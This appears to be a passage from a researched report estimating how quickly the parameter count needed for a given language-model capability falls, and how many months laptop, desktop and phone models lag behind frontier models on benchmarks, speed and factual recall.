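Parameter counts have also become less informative. GPT-3 and Edge0-145B have similar totals, but calling both "frontier-scale" hides a very large difference in how they work. GPT-3 uses all 175 billion of its parameters for every token, while Edge0-145B uses about 10 billion of its 145 billion. According to Edge0, more than half of its model's roughly 88 GB is vocabulary data, most of which sits unused on the drive at any moment.

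Among the models people have run on high-memory laptops, ability is only weakly linked to parameter count. According to Hugging Face, their best score on Artificial Analysis' general index of ability rose from 14 to 33 when gpt-oss-120B replaced dense models of about 70 billion parameters. Total parameters rose by about two-thirds, but the number used per token fell by over 90 percent. A model with GPT-3's abilities can run in far less than 87.5 GB of memory.

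## How fast does the size needed for a given ability fall?

In February 2023, less than three years after GPT-3 came out, Meta released LLaMA-13B. Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Meta reported that it beat GPT-3 on most tests, although GPT-3 had more than 13 times as many parameters. At 4 bits each, LLaMA-13B's parameters take up 6.5 GB, so the model could run on an ordinary laptop.

In April 2024, Microsoft published Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, and ran it on an iPhone 14. In Microsoft's comparison, Phi-3-mini scored about 69 percent on the MMLU exam, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored about 71. The gap was much wider on TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, where Phi-3-mini scored 64 percent and GPT-3.5 scored 86. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-3.5's size.

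In 2026, Alibaba reported that its Qwen3.6-27B model beats its Qwen3.5-397B, which is only a few months older, on coding. The new model needs less memory because it has about a fifteenth of the parameters. But it does more arithmetic per token, because it uses all 27 billion of its parameters for each token, while the older mixture-of-experts model uses 17 billion.

Comparisons like these give a rough halving time, the number of months in which the size needed for a given ability falls by half:

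**halving time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(old size ÷ new size)**

The table applies this to models with similar MMLU scores, as reported by their developers.

| Older model | Smaller model | MMLU scores | Size ratio | Months apart | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | LLaMA-13B | 44%, 47% | 13 | 33 | 8.8 months |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 44%, 47% | 357 | 52 | 6.1 months |
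| PaLM (540 billion) | Phi-3-mini | 69%, 69% | 142 | 25 | 3.4 months |

Part of this progress only corrected an old mistake, which was making models too large for their training compute. Under the Chinchilla recipe, GPT-3 would have had about 51 billion parameters and PaLM about 145 billion. Starting from those sizes, the last two halving times become about 8 and 5 months.

### What made small models better

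Developers can improve a small model by training it on far more text than the Chinchilla recipe suggests, which engineers call overtraining. A formula from the Chinchilla study shows how far this can go:

**loss = E + A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ training tokens^β**

E is the error that no model can avoid. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the constants in 2024 and found that α and β are both about 0.35. With their values, these models would all have the same loss as Chinchilla:

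| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1× |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3× |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 5.2× |
| Under 10.7 billion | No amount is enough | – |

The first halving takes little extra training compute, but the second takes much more. A third is impossible, because a model that small would have a higher loss than Chinchilla even with unlimited text. These figures extrapolate well beyond the original experiments, but they suggest that overtraining alone can shrink a model perhaps four- to sixfold. Developers have already used much of that gain. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), frontier models now train on up to 100 times the Chinchilla amount.

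Better data changes the constants in the formula, so it can take models past that limit. Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. The 2025 dataset cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, while the 2025 design cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the two would give.

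The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset came from a crawl of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han suggest that careful selection helps small models most, because these models have little room to store useless information.

Distillation gives a small model, the student, more to learn from each token. In ordinary training, a model sees only the word that came next in the text. A student can also see the probability that a larger model, the teacher, gave to every possible next word. After "the doctor picked up the", the teacher might give "phone" 30 percent and "chart" 20 percent, so the student learns about many reasonable continuations at once. Training then minimises this quantity, added up over all possible tokens:

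**distillation loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)**

Developers who can't see the teacher's probabilities can have the teacher write worked answers and train the student on them as ordinary text. DeepSeek tested this in its 2025 report on R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers and another by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. The distilled copy scored 73 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and the other scored 47 percent. Someone has to build the large model first, so small models that depend on distillation will always come later.

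In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics or coding, and training makes the steps in its successful attempts more likely. The model also learns to reason at length before answering, which improves its results without adding parameters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning models improved results about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute.

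### Direct measurements of size

The best-known estimate of how fast models shrink comes from Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They define a model's density as the ability it gets from each parameter:

**density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters**

The effective parameters are the size that a reference model would need to get the same test scores. Xiao and colleagues worked this out in three steps:

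1. They trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted a curve that relates size to loss on the answers to test questions.
2. They fitted a second curve that relates loss to test scores. For this they used stronger models, because the smallest ones did little better than guessing.
3. For each of 29 open-weight models, they started from its test scores and used the two curves to find the matching reference size, assuming 1 trillion training tokens.

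The five tests covered knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding. The first LLaMA models had densities below 0.1, while the best small models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density doubled roughly every 3.3 months, and the trend line fitted the record-setting models closely. The researchers later extended the study to 51 models released up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

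When density doubles, a model half the size can get the same scores, so the size needed also halves about every 3.5 months. At that rate, it shrinks by a factor of about 11 each year.

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) got a similar rate from test scores for over 5,000 open-weight models. For each date, Puri took all the models that had passed a given average score on six tests and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average of 35 percent, that size fell about tenfold in a year, which gives a halving time of 3.6 months. The result depends partly on which models people upload. If they upload many variations of one good small model, the measured size falls even though nobody has found a better method.

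The densing law has a different weakness. Its reference models all get 1 trillion training tokens, but Llama 3 got 15 trillion, so some of the rise in density comes from overtraining. Overtraining can't keep raising density at the same pace, because each further halving of model size takes much more text than the last.

The size needed for a fixed ability also cannot keep halving every 3.5 months. If it had done so since LLaMA-13B, a model with under 2 million parameters would match GPT-3 by now. Qwen2.5-0.5B uses more than 100 million parameters just for the table that turns tokens into numbers.

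The slowdown may already have begun for PaLM's level on MMLU. Phi-3-mini reached it with 3.8 billion parameters in April 2024. A year later, about 0.35 billion should have been enough according to the densing law, but Alibaba's new Qwen3 base models scored 73 percent with 4 billion parameters and only 63 percent with 1.7 billion. The law seems to apply to new abilities, while the models that have them are still much larger than necessary.

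### Training compute and price

Most other estimates measure how much compute developers need to train a model of a given ability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits a scaling law to over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of text prediction. An added term for the year separates the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. The paper estimates that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months.

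Tests of text prediction don't measure much of what developers have since improved. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, instead used about 40 tests of ability and 200 models. Few models had taken all the tests, so they gave each model an ability score and each test a difficulty score, much as chess ratings let people compare players who have never played each other. They found that the training compute needed for the same ability fell about sixfold per year. This estimate depends heavily on how much ability a model gains from extra compute alone, which is hard to measure from a small number of models.

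The highest well-known estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. The paper looks at the least compute used to reach each of several scores on Artificial Analysis' index. A weighted average gave a 60-fold fall per year, but the median was 16-fold, and results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Each trend is based on so few models that one unusual model can change the result a great deal. The paper's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2- to 200-fold.

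These rates don't apply directly to model size. If developers keep the number of training tokens per parameter the same, training compute grows with the square of the model's size. A fourfold saving in compute then only halves the size:

**halving time for size ≈ 2 × halving time for training compute**

On this basis, the size needed for a given ability halves about every 16 months according to the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, about every 9 months according to the 2025 one, and every 4 to 6 months according to MIRI's figures. Developers can shrink models faster than this by using the compute they save to overtrain the smaller models, within the limits described above.

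In one of MIRI's own examples, training compute fell much more than model size. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which came out about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. Its total size was only 2.4 times smaller, which gives a halving time for size of about six months. The newer model also reasoned at length before answering.

Price is an even less direct measure of how much memory a model needs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running whole tests between April 2024 and November 2025, so a model that writes more tokens counts as more expensive. The price of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold per year. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at open-weight models, which companies can't mark up much, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining decline was about threefold per year.

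*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this estimate half the weight in its average of four measures, because it concerns the cost of running models. Even so, the 90 percent range runs from 1.5- to 6.8-fold. The price fell 31-fold per year for the highest group of scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. This fits the idea that the price of a new ability falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

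A lower price can even come with a larger model, as with mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3.

| Source | What falls | Fall per year | Its halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Parameters for a test score | 11× | 3.5 months |
| Puri | Parameters for a test score | 10× | 3.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Training compute for text prediction | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training compute for general ability | 6× | 4.6 months |
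| MIRI | Training compute for an index score | 16–60× | 2–3 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a test score | 5–10× | 3.6–5.2 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price, better methods only | 3× | 7.6 months |

### Facts don't shrink

Phi-3-mini's poor quiz score reflects a general pattern. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem from a few rules, but it has to store facts such as the date a particular bridge opened.

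Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested whether the densing law applies to facts, using 1,400 questions that ranged from capital cities to the work of little-known researchers. If it did, models of the same size would score about 1.3 percentage points higher each month. Across 100 open-weight models, the actual gain was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Making a model ten times larger raised its score by about 16 points.

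Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran the analysis and found that about a tenth of the questions in the dataset were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing these and a scoring error reduced the estimate of GPT-5.5's size from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, so the size estimate deserves little trust. But the finding of no improvement over time held up in every check they ran. They also point out that Xiao and colleagues never meant their law to cover obscure facts.

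Li cites earlier research estimating that a model can store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model could therefore store at most about 4 GB of facts, however well its developers train it. A small model can look facts up instead, but it needs enough stored knowledge to search for the right things, and searching takes time.

### Do small models miss out on better methods?

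Some methods save a lot of compute in large training runs and very little in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ operations and multiplies it by a thousand at 10²⁵. If most progress works this way, a rate measured on the largest models could be far too high for small ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for this effect by training models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They removed modern features one at a time and compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design. The transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved.

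In small training runs, all the improvements considered together gave a gain of less than 100-fold, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023. Extrapolating to the larger runs of 2023 raised the estimated gain to 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the move to transformers and the switch to the Chinchilla recipe accounted for 88 percent of that gain.

This is less of a problem for phone owners than it seems, because "small" here means trained with little compute, and the best models with few parameters are trained with a great deal. Meta used about 7 × 10²³ operations to train Llama 3 8B, more than twice what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Because Meta paid for that training, people who run the model at home benefit from methods that work only at large scale. People who train their own models benefit much less. In Patel and Han's experiments, which used at most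 10¹⁹ operations, efficiency improved only 1.57-fold per year.

The result is a reason to expect slower progress, since developers can't switch to transformers or the Chinchilla recipe a second time. However, the study only covers models up to 2023, before reinforcement learning had much effect.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that developers may have found large-scale methods because their compute was growing and they were looking for ways to use it. If so, developers with strict memory limits might find methods that suit small models.

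### Are small models just good at tests?

Developers know which tests people use to compare models and can train for them. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions intended to raise its scores, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Comparing the two on mathematics and code therefore makes Qwen3 look more efficient than comparing them on everything they learned would.

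This particularly affects the densing law, because its trend line follows the record-setting models. A small model trained on the test questions could set a record and make the line steeper. To reduce this risk, Xiao and colleagues tested only base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They acknowledge that developers increasingly mix instruction data into the earlier stage of training too.

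Training for a test can still produce useful skills. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* makes this point, noting that Llama 2 probably contains more information about old internet spam than newer models do, but that losing it doesn't matter. The gains do need to carry over to other tasks, and the evidence that they do is mixed.

Whether a cheap model seems to have caught up with an earlier top model depends on which tests are used. Kaliaperumal compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model of undisclosed size, with GPT-5.5, which had been OpenAI's best model eleven weeks earlier. Luna scored higher on 7 of the 10 tests of practical work but lower on 14 of the 23 tests overall. On a test of finding details in long texts, Luna scored 41 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 82 percent.

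### Longer reasoning saves memory but takes time

A small reasoning model may match a larger one by writing thousands of extra tokens, but on a personal device the user has to wait for all of them. Qwen3.6-27B writes about 31 tokens per second on an M5 Max laptop, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take more than five minutes. The extra tokens also take up memory in the KV cache.

Smaller models generate tokens faster, which offsets some of the time lost when they need more tokens to reach the same answer. A dense model half the size takes just as long if it needs twice as many tokens, and five times as long if it needs ten times as many.

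Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond came with higher spending on running the models, though the share was much smaller for mathematics and coding. So for users who won't wait longer for an answer, models that reason at length may be shrinking more slowly than their scores suggest. This doesn't weaken the densing law much, because Xiao and colleagues didn't test reasoning models.

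Waiting is acceptable for many tasks, such as having a laptop work on a program overnight, but it doesn't help when a model is far too large to fit in memory.

### A range of halving times

These estimates are too far apart to average sensibly, so it is better to use three rates:

| Case | Halving time | Reduction in one year | Reduction in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3.5 months | 11× | 116× |
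| Middle | 6 months | 4× | 16× |
| Slow | 12 months | 2× | 4× |

The densing law gives the fast rate, and Puri's data support it. This rate is most plausible for the first year or two after a new ability appears, particularly in mathematics and coding, where distillation and reinforcement learning work well. It could also persist if AI speeds up research. Patel and Han mention the suggestion that automated researchers could improve training data by trying many versions and measuring the results.

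The middle rate is the most reasonable single figure for general use. It matches the fall in size from GPT-3 to Qwen2.5-0.5B over more than four years, and the change between the two Qwen models in MIRI's example. It is slower than the directly measured rates because those follow record-setting models on popular tests and include gains from overtraining that developers can't repeat indefinitely. It is faster than most of the rates converted from training compute because developers have been deliberately making models smaller.

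The slow rate lies between the halving times of 9 and 16 months converted from estimates by Ho and colleagues. It suits people who need a small model to do well on a broad range of tasks without the model spending much longer on reasoning. It would also be the better guess if the gains from overtraining are nearly exhausted and nobody finds another change as large as the transformer.

None of the three rates applies to obscure facts, for which the size needed has hardly fallen at all.

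## How far behind the frontier are the models that personal devices run now?

One way to measure the gap is to find how long ago a data-centre model first did as well as the best model that fits on a device. In August 2025 Epoch AI did this for gaming graphics cards and found a lag of about 6 to 12 months.

Epoch AI first worked out which models fit on consumer GPUs. It allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter for a 4-bit model, about 7 GB for the KV cache of an 8,000-token conversation, and 2 GB for other working data. By this estimate, the 24 GB RTX 4090 can hold a model of about 28 billion parameters, and the 32 GB RTX 5090 can hold one of about 40 billion. It then collected scores for the best open-weight models within those limits. It fitted one trend line to the small models that set records and another to frontier models, and measured the average time between the two lines.

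| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Average of many tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of the MMLU exam | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LMArena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, is a typical case. It scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent.

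The lag was longer on LMArena, perhaps because its visitors ask whatever they like, so developers can't prepare for particular questions. But that 12.4-month lag is an average over about two years in which the small models were catching up. They gained about 125 rating points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models. By July 2025 the highest-rated small model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, was close to o1's rating, and o1 was then under eight months old.

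Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. An 8,000-token conversation is also short for a reasoning model. At 20,000 tokens, the cache would grow from 7 GB to 16 GB, leaving less room for parameters.

Newer designs need less cache. Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, needs about 1.8 GB of cache for 128,000 tokens. With a cache that small, an RTX 5090 could run a model of about 50 billion parameters, by Epoch AI's method.

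### Two models from August 2026

Meta released Muse Glimmer and Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B in August 2026. At 4 bits, each takes roughly 15 to 18 GB, so either fits on an RTX 5090 or a well-equipped MacBook.

The table gives their scores on the version of Artificial Analysis' index in use that summer. The frontier scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The Qwen3.8 and GLM-5.2 scores come from Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026), and the other two come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026).

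| Model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 55 |
| GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) | mid-2026 | 53 |
| **Qwen3.8 27B** | August 2026 | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 46 |
| Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters) | January 2026 | 36 |
| **Muse Glimmer** | August 2026 | 35 |

Artificial Analysis changed its grading slightly between June and August, but Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that most scores moved by less than a point.

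GPT-5.5 had passed Qwen3.8 27B's score of 52 about four months earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell well short of that score in February, so frontier models probably first reached it between February and April. That puts Qwen3.8 27B four to six months behind the frontier. It also came within a point of GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many parameters.

Muse Glimmer was further behind the frontier, by about a year when it came out. This estimate is indirect, because it relies on Muse Glimmer roughly matching Kimi K2.5, which falls between OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025) on Epoch AI's index. Two models of nearly the same size, released in the same month, can be half a year or more apart in capability, so a device's lag depends on which one its owner chooses.

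Artificial Analysis has since made its index much harder, so scores have fallen without the models getting worse. Qwen3.8 27B now scores 20 (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*) and Muse Glimmer scores 6 (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Glimmer*). GPT-5.5 fell from 55 in June to 38 on a version from before the latest revision (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-5.5 (Xhigh)*). Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, warns that scores from different versions can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

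### Why private tests give longer lags

Large open-weight models give a useful comparison, because their lag doesn't depend on a device's memory. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight models of any size have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5.

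Open-weight models lag further behind closed models on benchmarks whose questions developers can't see. In spring 2026, they were about 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. These figures come from about 110 cases, across 17 benchmarks, in which an open-weight model passed a score that a closed model had already passed. The lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since on both kinds of benchmark.

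The most likely explanation is that developers train open-weight models for the tests, which inflates their scores on public benchmarks. Test questions can also spread across the web and end up in training data by accident. The large companies with closed models train for tests too, but they also learn what works in practice from how their many business customers use the models.

Some of the difference may come from how the tests are run. Testers with private questions often send them to hosting companies that promise not to keep the data, and some of these companies run open-weight models with bugs that lower the models' scores. OpenAI has also had access to part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark usually counted as private, which could make closed models look further ahead.

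Artificial Analysis has been raising the share of its index that relies on private test sets, to make the index harder to game. The share was 20 percent in June 2026. It rose to 40 percent in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and later to 45 percent, and it has been over half since October.

Qwen3.8 27B's lag of 4 to 6 months is therefore measured mostly on public benchmarks. If private tests lengthen the lag as much for small models as for open-weight models in general, Qwen3.8 27B would be about 8 to 10 months behind on private tests.

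Epoch AI's index also suggests a longer lag for this class. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, scored 144.9 in February 2026, below the 147.3 that OpenAI's o3 had scored ten months earlier. The lag is highly uncertain because Epoch AI's range for the Qwen model's score runs from 141 to 151.

### What phones can do

Ordinary benchmarks can barely distinguish between phone models, because most models of a few billion parameters score close to zero on long work tasks. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a separate benchmark for phone models.

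Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* describes five tests that count equally:

- BFCL tests whether a model can choose the right software tool, use it over several turns, and decline when no tool fits.
- IFBench tests exact instructions, such as word counts and formatting rules.
- AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge. Half the score is for correct answers and half for not guessing.
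- GPQA Diamond is the same science exam that Epoch AI used.
- MATH-500 consists of competition mathematics problems for high-school students.

Each model runs at 4 bits or fewer, as it would on a phone. It has 16,000 tokens for the question, its reasoning and the answer, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) gives the first results, for 41 compressed models, 33 of which ran successfully on an iPhone 17 Pro. The table shows four of the best. "Time" is for the standard test of a 1,024-token question and a 256-token reply. A dash means Artificial Analysis gives no figure.

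| Model | Score | Score with one minute per answer | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 18 | 21.4 s | 4.0 GB |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 38 | 8.0 s | 2.3 GB |
| Qwen3.5 9B (reasoning) | 61 | 14 | over 25 s | 6.9 GB |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 58 | 47 | 5.7 s | – |

Phone models are strongest at science and mathematics. Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 67 percent on GPQA Diamond and 96 percent on MATH-500. OpenAI's o1 scored 75 and 96 percent in December 2024, and Anthropic's best model in October 2024 scored 60 percent on GPQA Diamond. Nanbeige is therefore at about the level of the late-2024 frontier in science. Qwen3.5 9B, in its non-reasoning mode, scored 79 percent on GPQA Diamond, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached in February 2025. These frontier models were 18 to 20 months old when Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark.

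That estimate applies only if the user waits for the model to finish. Nanbeige writes 14 tokens per second on the phone, or about 850 in a minute, which leaves most of its reasoning unfinished. With a one-minute limit, its score falls from 63 to 18. The new iPhone's faster memory should help, but even at 1.5 times the speed, Nanbeige would write only about 1,300 tokens in a minute.

People who want quick answers on a phone therefore have to use models that reason briefly or not at all. Frontier models mostly worked that way until September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that phones are about two years behind the frontier for quick answers.

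Phones could run models closer in capability to the laptop models above if the binary version of Qwen3.6-27B proves reliable in daily use, or if Edge0's claims about its phone model prove accurate.

### Facts take up space

Small models are worst at recalling facts. AA-Omniscience tests this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The phone model with the best recall, Ornith-1.0-9B, answered 15 percent correctly. Gemini 3 Pro had answered just over half correctly in November 2025.

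*Physics of Language Models* (Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, 2024) measured how many facts a model can hold. It trained models of many sizes on generated biographies of made-up people, so that the exact amount of information in the text could be calculated. Models stored around 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact about 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when they saw it 100 times.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models could memorise at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure is higher partly because it counts everything a model can memorise, including text that states no facts.

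At 2 bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter phone model can hold at most 0.75 GB of facts, and a 27-billion-parameter laptop model 6.75 GB. For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold all the facts in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

A 9-billion-parameter model misses 85 percent of the questions because its training text mentions most obscure facts only a few times, far too rarely for the model to store them efficiently. The model also has to use the same parameters for grammar, code and everything else it learns.

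Compression can reduce the capacity further. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce it, but simple rounding to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. Better rounding methods may lose less.

A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts per layer, on the other hand, stored only 1.3 times less factual knowledge than a dense model of the same total size, although it used under 9 percent of its parameters for each token. A phone that kept the experts in storage could therefore draw on many more facts, with less slowdown than a large dense model would cause.

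Small models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer when they lack a fact. When LFM2.5-2.6B doesn't give a correct answer, it avoids a wrong one 79 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for Nanbeige4.2-3B and 1 percent for one version of Qwen3.5 9B. LFM2.5-2.6B is the smallest of the three, so size doesn't explain the difference. Its developer presumably trained it to decline. Larger models aren't necessarily better. By the same measure, Qwen3.6-27B avoids a wrong answer 51 percent of the time and Muse Glimmer 18 percent.

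### Can search make up for missing facts?

There is good evidence that looking facts up works when the question is simple.

Gautier Izacard and colleagues at Meta (2022) built Atlas, an 11-billion-parameter model that retrieves relevant passages before it answers. With only 64 training examples, it correctly answered 42 percent of the questions in a set taken from real Google searches. It beat PaLM, a model with about 50 times as many parameters, by about 3 percentage points.

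Jan-nano, a 4-billion-parameter model from 2025, scored 83 percent on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, when it could search the web. GPT-4o scored 38 percent without search. Jan-nano takes up about 2 GB with 4-bit weights, so it fits easily on a phone.

On harder questions, a search tool is of little use to a model that hasn't learned to search well. BrowseComp, a benchmark that OpenAI published in April 2025, consists of questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. GPT-4o answered 0.6 percent of them correctly without web access and 1.9 percent with it. OpenAI's Deep Research, a model trained to search persistently, answered about half correctly.

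A recent Android phone processed input at 340 tokens per second in Qualcomm's test, so it would take about half a minute to process 10,000 tokens of search results. Unless the documents are already on the device, the user also gives up some privacy by sending the search terms over the internet to someone else.

### Long tasks and exact instructions

Looking things up doesn't help much when a model fails to follow instructions. The best phone model on IFBench, LFM2.5-2.6B, followed all the instructions in only 59 percent of prompts. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench from its main index in June 2026 because it no longer separated frontier models. The highest score by a phone model on the tool-calling test was 77 percent.

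Some of these failures may come from the software around the model, though the result is the same for the user. A model's request to use a tool counts as a failure if the phone's program can't read its format, and Artificial Analysis notes that software for running models on phones is less mature than data-centre software.

Laptop models are much more reliable but still weak at long tasks. GDPval-AA tests models on realistic office tasks, with other AI models judging the results. Each model then gets a chess-style rating, on a scale that puts human workers at 1,000 points.

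| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,818 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,531 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1,141 |
| Muse Glimmer | 953 |

Under the Elo formula used in chess, a gap of 390 points means the judges would prefer Qwen3.6-27B's work to GPT-5.5's about one time in ten. They would prefer it to Claude Fable 5's about one time in fifty. These gaps look much larger than those on general knowledge exams, partly because mistakes add up over a long task.

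Small models can beat some data-centre models at some kinds of practical work. On a test of banking customer service, Muse Glimmer scored 24 percent, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model that runs in data centres, scored 18 percent.

### The cost of long reasoning on slow hardware

Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on the current index at its highest reasoning setting, 16 at its lowest, and 10 without reasoning. At the highest setting, it takes 28.8 minutes per task on data-centre hardware and generates about 64 tokens per second, which works out to roughly 110,000 tokens per task.

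The table shows estimates of how long the same task would take at home. The laptop speed of 31 tokens per second comes from measurements of Qwen3.6-27B, which is the same size. The other speeds are each device's memory bandwidth divided by 15 GB, then reduced by 25%.

| Device | Tokens/s | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop with an RTX 5090 | 90 | 20 minutes |
| High-memory laptop, M5 Max | 31 | 1 hour |
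| Ordinary laptop with 32 GB | 8 | nearly 4 hours |

These times are optimistic, since generation slows as the KV cache grows. Shorter jobs are more practical. An NVIDIA RTX Spark laptop running Qwen3.8 27B completed Artificial Analysis' set of tasks for local agents in 18.7 minutes.

The problem is worse on phones. Qwen3.5 9B generated 74.5 million tokens over the phone benchmark and still hit the token limit before finishing 29 percent of its answers. Google's Gemma 4 E4B scored within two points of it using 5.2 million tokens. When Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 64,000 tokens, Ling 3.0 Tiny ranked first with a score of 66. But the cache for 64,000 tokens doesn't fit in a phone's memory, and generating that many at 55 tokens per second would take about 20 minutes.

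### How many everyday questions can a local model answer?

Most people don't spend their day setting graduate-level science problems, so benchmarks may exaggerate how much they would lose by using a local model. Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested this with a million real chat questions and reasoning problems. They ran more than 20 models with up to 20 billion active parameters on eight kinds of chip, and calculated:

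**intelligence per watt = share of questions answered well ÷ power used**

The best local model of 2023 handled 23 percent of the questions, and the best of 2025 handled 71 percent. A program that always picked the most suitable local model for each question would raise the share to 89 percent. Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold over the same two years, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. Data-centre chips still achieved at least 1.4 times the intelligence per watt of local chips when running the same models.

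The 89 percent is an upper limit, because no program can always predict which model will do best. The study also uses a broad definition of "local". Its limit of 20 billion applies only to active parameters, so it includes gpt-oss-120B, which needs far more memory than most people's laptops have.

More importantly, every question in the study needed only one reply. People increasingly use AI for long tasks such as writing software, where small models do worst. The result is good evidence that a well-equipped laptop can handle most ordinary chatbot questions, but weak evidence about whether it can replace a frontier model for work.

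### The lag for each kind of device

| Device | Best models it can run | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop with 512 GB | Open-weight models up to about 900 billion parameters | 4–10 months |
| Gaming graphics card or high-memory laptop | About 30 billion parameters | 4–12 months |
| Ordinary laptop | 35-billion mixture-of-experts model with 32 GB, or about 9 billion parameters with 16 GB | 10–18 months |
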